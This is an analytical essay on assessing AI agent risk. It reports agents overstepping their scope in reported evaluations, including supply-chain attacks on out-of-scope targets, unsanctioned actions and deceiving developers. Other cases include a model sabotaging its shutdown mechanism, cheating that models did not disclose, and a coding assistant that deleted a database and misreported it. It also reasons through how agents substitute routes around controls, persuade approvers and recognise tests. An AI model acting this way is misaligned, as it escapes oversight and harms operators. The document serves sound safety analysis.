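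Drawing the loops may also reveal items missing from the inventory, such as shared channels between agents. The sources Carlucci and colleagues used included a warning from Anthropic that models would find unmonitored channels, but their STPA diagram contains only one agent. An analyst who adds a second agent and draws everything that can pass between the two is more likely to find such a channel before the agents do.

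## Strategic behaviour and motive

Fault trees suit a valve better than an agent, because an analyst who blocks one event in the tree usually leaves the chances of the others unchanged. Fitting a second valve next to a worn one does not make the worn one fail more often. An agent works towards a goal, so it can respond to a control by trying something else.

A model can try to get past a boundary without any wish to escape. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, suggests that OpenAI's model treated the boundary around its test as an obstacle to completing its task. Operators often welcome the same persistence, for example when a coding agent finds another way to run a test after a tool breaks.

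### How a response can cancel a control

In the coding-agent tree, blocking funds reduced the risk by 35%, but only if the chance of hijacking a computer stayed at 0.1. The block removed a 0.054 chance of getting compute, which was the chance that the agent could buy it but not hijack it. If s is the share of this loss that the agent makes up by trying harder to hijack, then:

reduction in risk = 35% × (1 − s)

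If the agent makes up for half the loss, the chance of hijacking rises to 0.127 and the reduction falls to about 18%. If it makes up for the whole loss, the chance is 0.154 and the company has gained nothing. If it more than makes up for the loss, blocking funds increases the risk.

This may not take much extra effort. If each hijacking attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the agent roughly a 10% chance and 17 give it nearly 16%. If the seven extra attempts take only as long as opening a hosting account would have, the agent spends no more time overall.

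An agent's ability to compare routes also affects which controls are worth having. Suppose three routes would succeed 10%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the agent can try only one. Blocking the best route lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%, because the agent switches to the next best. Blocking the two best routes lowers it to 1%. A company that measures the risk after adding only one control might wrongly conclude that such controls are useless.

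### When substitution is weak or strong

| Condition | Weak substitution | Strong substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Every route needs the same enabler | Several routes have no enabler in common |
| Cost of another attempt | High, as when a bank closes an application after one bad document | Almost nothing, as when an agent runs another script |
| Failed attempts | They raise an alarm | They look like ordinary work |
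| Time | An action limit soon ends the task | The agent runs unattended for days |
| Learning | Each agent starts from nothing | Agents can read what others have tried |

OpenAI's July evaluation met nearly all the conditions for strong substitution, and agents that had lost one route to the internet found another within about a day. But agents that keep looking do not always succeed. In AISI's July test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 did not complete the challenge in any run in which it took unsanctioned actions. An account in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) attributes this to vigilant people, the defences of the platforms the model used, and a limited budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

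The company can measure substitution. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* recommends testing what an agent does when its task is blocked or a tool fails. The company could cut off access to the package server during a harmless task in a sealed environment. If the agent reports the problem and stops, substitution is probably weak for that task. If it tries something else, the company has found a route to add to its tree.

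### People who can grant access

An agent that lacks an enabler can ask for it, so everyone who can grant access is a possible route. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees can approve new access and the agent has an independent 2% chance of persuading each. Asking all of them gives it a 33% chance of at least one approval, compared with 4% if there are only two approvers. An agent that can tell who is easiest to persuade would do better. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of approvers and showing each of them any earlier refusals of the same request.

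Agents have already tried to deceive people without being instructed to. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI described deception in the July test as "a by-product of pursuing the task". AISI also accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, got malicious code into simulated open-source projects by deceiving their developers. Simulated developers may be easier to deceive than real ones, so the result is better evidence of what the model will try than of how often it would succeed.

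Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Two earlier OpenAI models never asked. Asking is an improvement, but it only protects people if the server treats an unanswered request as a refusal.

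People also grant access without any persuasion. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how its writer grew tired of Claude Code's approval requests and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. The article argues that people can supervise agents much as they supervise employees, and need not cede much power to them. Ceding less power is good advice, but the writer's experience suggests that people easily stop following it.

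### Tests that a model recognises

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of real runs, recognises 70% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 3% of tests. They could recover the true rate by dividing by 0.3, the share of tests the model did not recognise, but only if they knew that share. If the model recognised every test, testers would learn nothing from the results about its behaviour elsewhere.

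Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid with real people. AISI considers this kind of awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, and concludes only that the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, models averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 for situational awareness, which included telling testing from deployment and finding a monitoring program among other files. They averaged only 0.18 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse when being evaluated. The sandbagging tests stated the conditions in the prompt, so they may not show what a model does when it works out for itself that it is being tested.

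### Abilities that testers miss

Testers can also underestimate a model because they give it too little time, poor tools or no expert help. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and it weakens any argument that an agent is safe because it failed a test.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a tester with a five-hour limit would have recorded 12 failures. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have missed at least half of its successes.

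AISI says the results show the models' minimum capabilities, since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve their performance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also says the test may have been easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models were following instructions to attack, so their success is evidence of capability, not of a propensity to attack without instructions.

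When the company relies on a test that the model failed, it should record how much time and money the model had and which tools it could use. Anyone who later gives the model more of these will then know that the result may no longer apply.

### Equal access, unequal risk

In its September simulation, AISI gave three OpenAI models the same kind of task with their cyber classifiers switched off. It counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people use) on a target outside its scope. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

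The July test on the live internet showed a similar spread between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, while five other models took none in 44. The true rate for those five could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below 21%. A company could therefore change its risk several-fold by switching models, even if it kept all permissions the same.

The 29.2% figure measures completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as propensity. To illustrate with invented attempt rates, if Sol attempted attacks in 40% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those, it would complete attacks in 6% of runs. If Astra attempted attacks in only 35% of runs but succeeded in 85% of those, it would complete attacks in about 30% of runs. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the earlier models, so skill is probably not the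 whole explanation.

In OpenAI's own tests, the models ranked in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

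Both sets of results can be right, because propensity depends on the task and the setting. AISI designed its simulation using information from earlier incidents. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news article in Punto Informatico, reports that AISI also gave Astra a summary of previous failed attempts. That summary may have made Astra more likely to pursue a target outside the scope. The company therefore needs to test a new model on its own work.

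OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico also links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found. On these accounts, OpenAI held the model back because of how it tended to behave, although most safety frameworks set their thresholds by capability.

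### Prompted and unprompted behaviour

Evidence about motive is stronger when the researchers did not ask for the behaviour.

| Evidence | What researchers asked for | What the models did unasked |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Solve a hacking task within its scope | Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it |
| AISI's Astra simulation | Attack the permitted systems | Astra and Sol sometimes attacked others |
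| Palisade Research's shutdown tests | Solve a task, in some versions with an instruction to allow shutdown | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials |
| Published examples from the *Behavioural Framework* simulations | Pursue a risky aim, or work under strong pressure towards one | The models chose some of the steps |

AISI uses "cheating" to mean taking an action outside the scope of the task. Models did not reliably disclose cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A monitor that reads only this reasoning could therefore miss the cheating.

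None of the unprompted cases establishes that a model wanted power for its own sake. In most of them, the model was trying to finish a task, as METR had also found among the companies' internal agents.

Some commentators think the remedy is to state the task's limits properly. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, a law scholar argues that people who do not specify a program's limits should not be surprised when it pursues every option. AISI tried this by rewriting its instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

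### Scoring motive as well as capability

The *Behavioural Framework*, published in November 2026, offers one way to take motive into account. The three scores that its researchers multiply together have these parts:

- **Motive** covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).
- **Capability** covers autonomy, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
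- **Monitoring evasion** covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

They measure these 13 aspects with 29 tasks and average the results within each group. In the simulations used to check the scores, a run counts as a failure only if the agent completes the harmful objective and an older model, GPT-4.1, does not detect it when reviewing the record.

The correlation of 0.84 with failure rates is based on only 13 models, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. No model scored above 0.17 overall, yet Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro is more useful for choosing a model. The two were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to differences in monitoring evasion.

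The three factors are probably not independent. When the researchers switched on extended reasoning in Qwen models, motive scores rose by 18% to 33%, and capability generally improved too. If one change raised all three scores by 20%, their product would rise by 73%. Persuasion and deception are also partly skills, although the framework counts them as monitoring evasion. The researchers acknowledge that multiplying the scores does not settle how the factors interact.

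Some of the motive tasks are debatable. One measures curiosity by how often a model asks for clarification about ambiguous requests. A higher score counts as more risk, but most operators would want a coding agent to ask.

The scores helped the researchers choose what to fix. Training Qwen3.5-27B against only its worst motive problems reduced failures from 32% to 25%, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. Training against all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but hurt benchmark performance more. When the researchers also told the monitor which forms of evasion to expect, failures fell to 22%.

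That still leaves more than one case in five. The framework does not score access separately, because the scenario determines what each model can access. An operator could prevent some of the remaining failures by removing a tool or permission, without retraining the model.

### Seven behavioural warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology assesses motive through observable behaviour. It borrows a method intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, in which analysts decide beforehand which signs to look for, then record each one that appears.

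| Indicator | Behaviour to look for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting tools, permissions or data beyond what the operator allowed |
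| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less reliable or safe after release |

The institute combines these signs into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree, raise the level to 2. Consistent patterns across deployments raise it to 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm.

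The levels are hard to apply consistently. In one of the institute's examples, a coding assistant deleted a live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. The institute links this case to three indicators. As an isolated incident it fits level 2, but it also has several features of level 4. The institute takes no position on the current level.

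Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest indicator for the company to monitor, because staff can compare network connections and permission requests with the agent's inventory. To identify scheming or goal misgeneralisation, staff have to judge what the agent was trying to do. Members of the institute's working group also warn that developers need continuous monitoring after release, because testing beforehand will not be enough.

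### Limits that work whatever the motive

An engineer who closes a connection does not need to know why an agent might use it. Suppose two models attempt harmful acts at the rates in AISI's simulation, 292 and 63 times in 1,000 runs. A control that stops 90% of attempts would let through about 29 and 6. Removing the access these acts require would let through none from either model, so a company benefits even if it has misjudged which model it is using.

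This argument is weaker if the agent can influence the limit. If the more dangerous model gets past the control half the time, 146 attempts succeed instead of 29. Access limits are fully independent of motive only if the agent cannot regain access, by itself or through other people.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. This is a serious problem for controls that depend on monitoring, but less of one for a closed connection, which staff can test without detecting the agent's aims.

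Motive matters most for access that the task requires. The coding agent has to change code, so the company cannot remove that permission and has to rely partly on the model's propensity and on review. Tests of propensity can help the company choose a model and decide how closely to check its work. Good test results are a poor reason to restore access that the agent does not need, because the same model can do well in one set of tests and badly in another.
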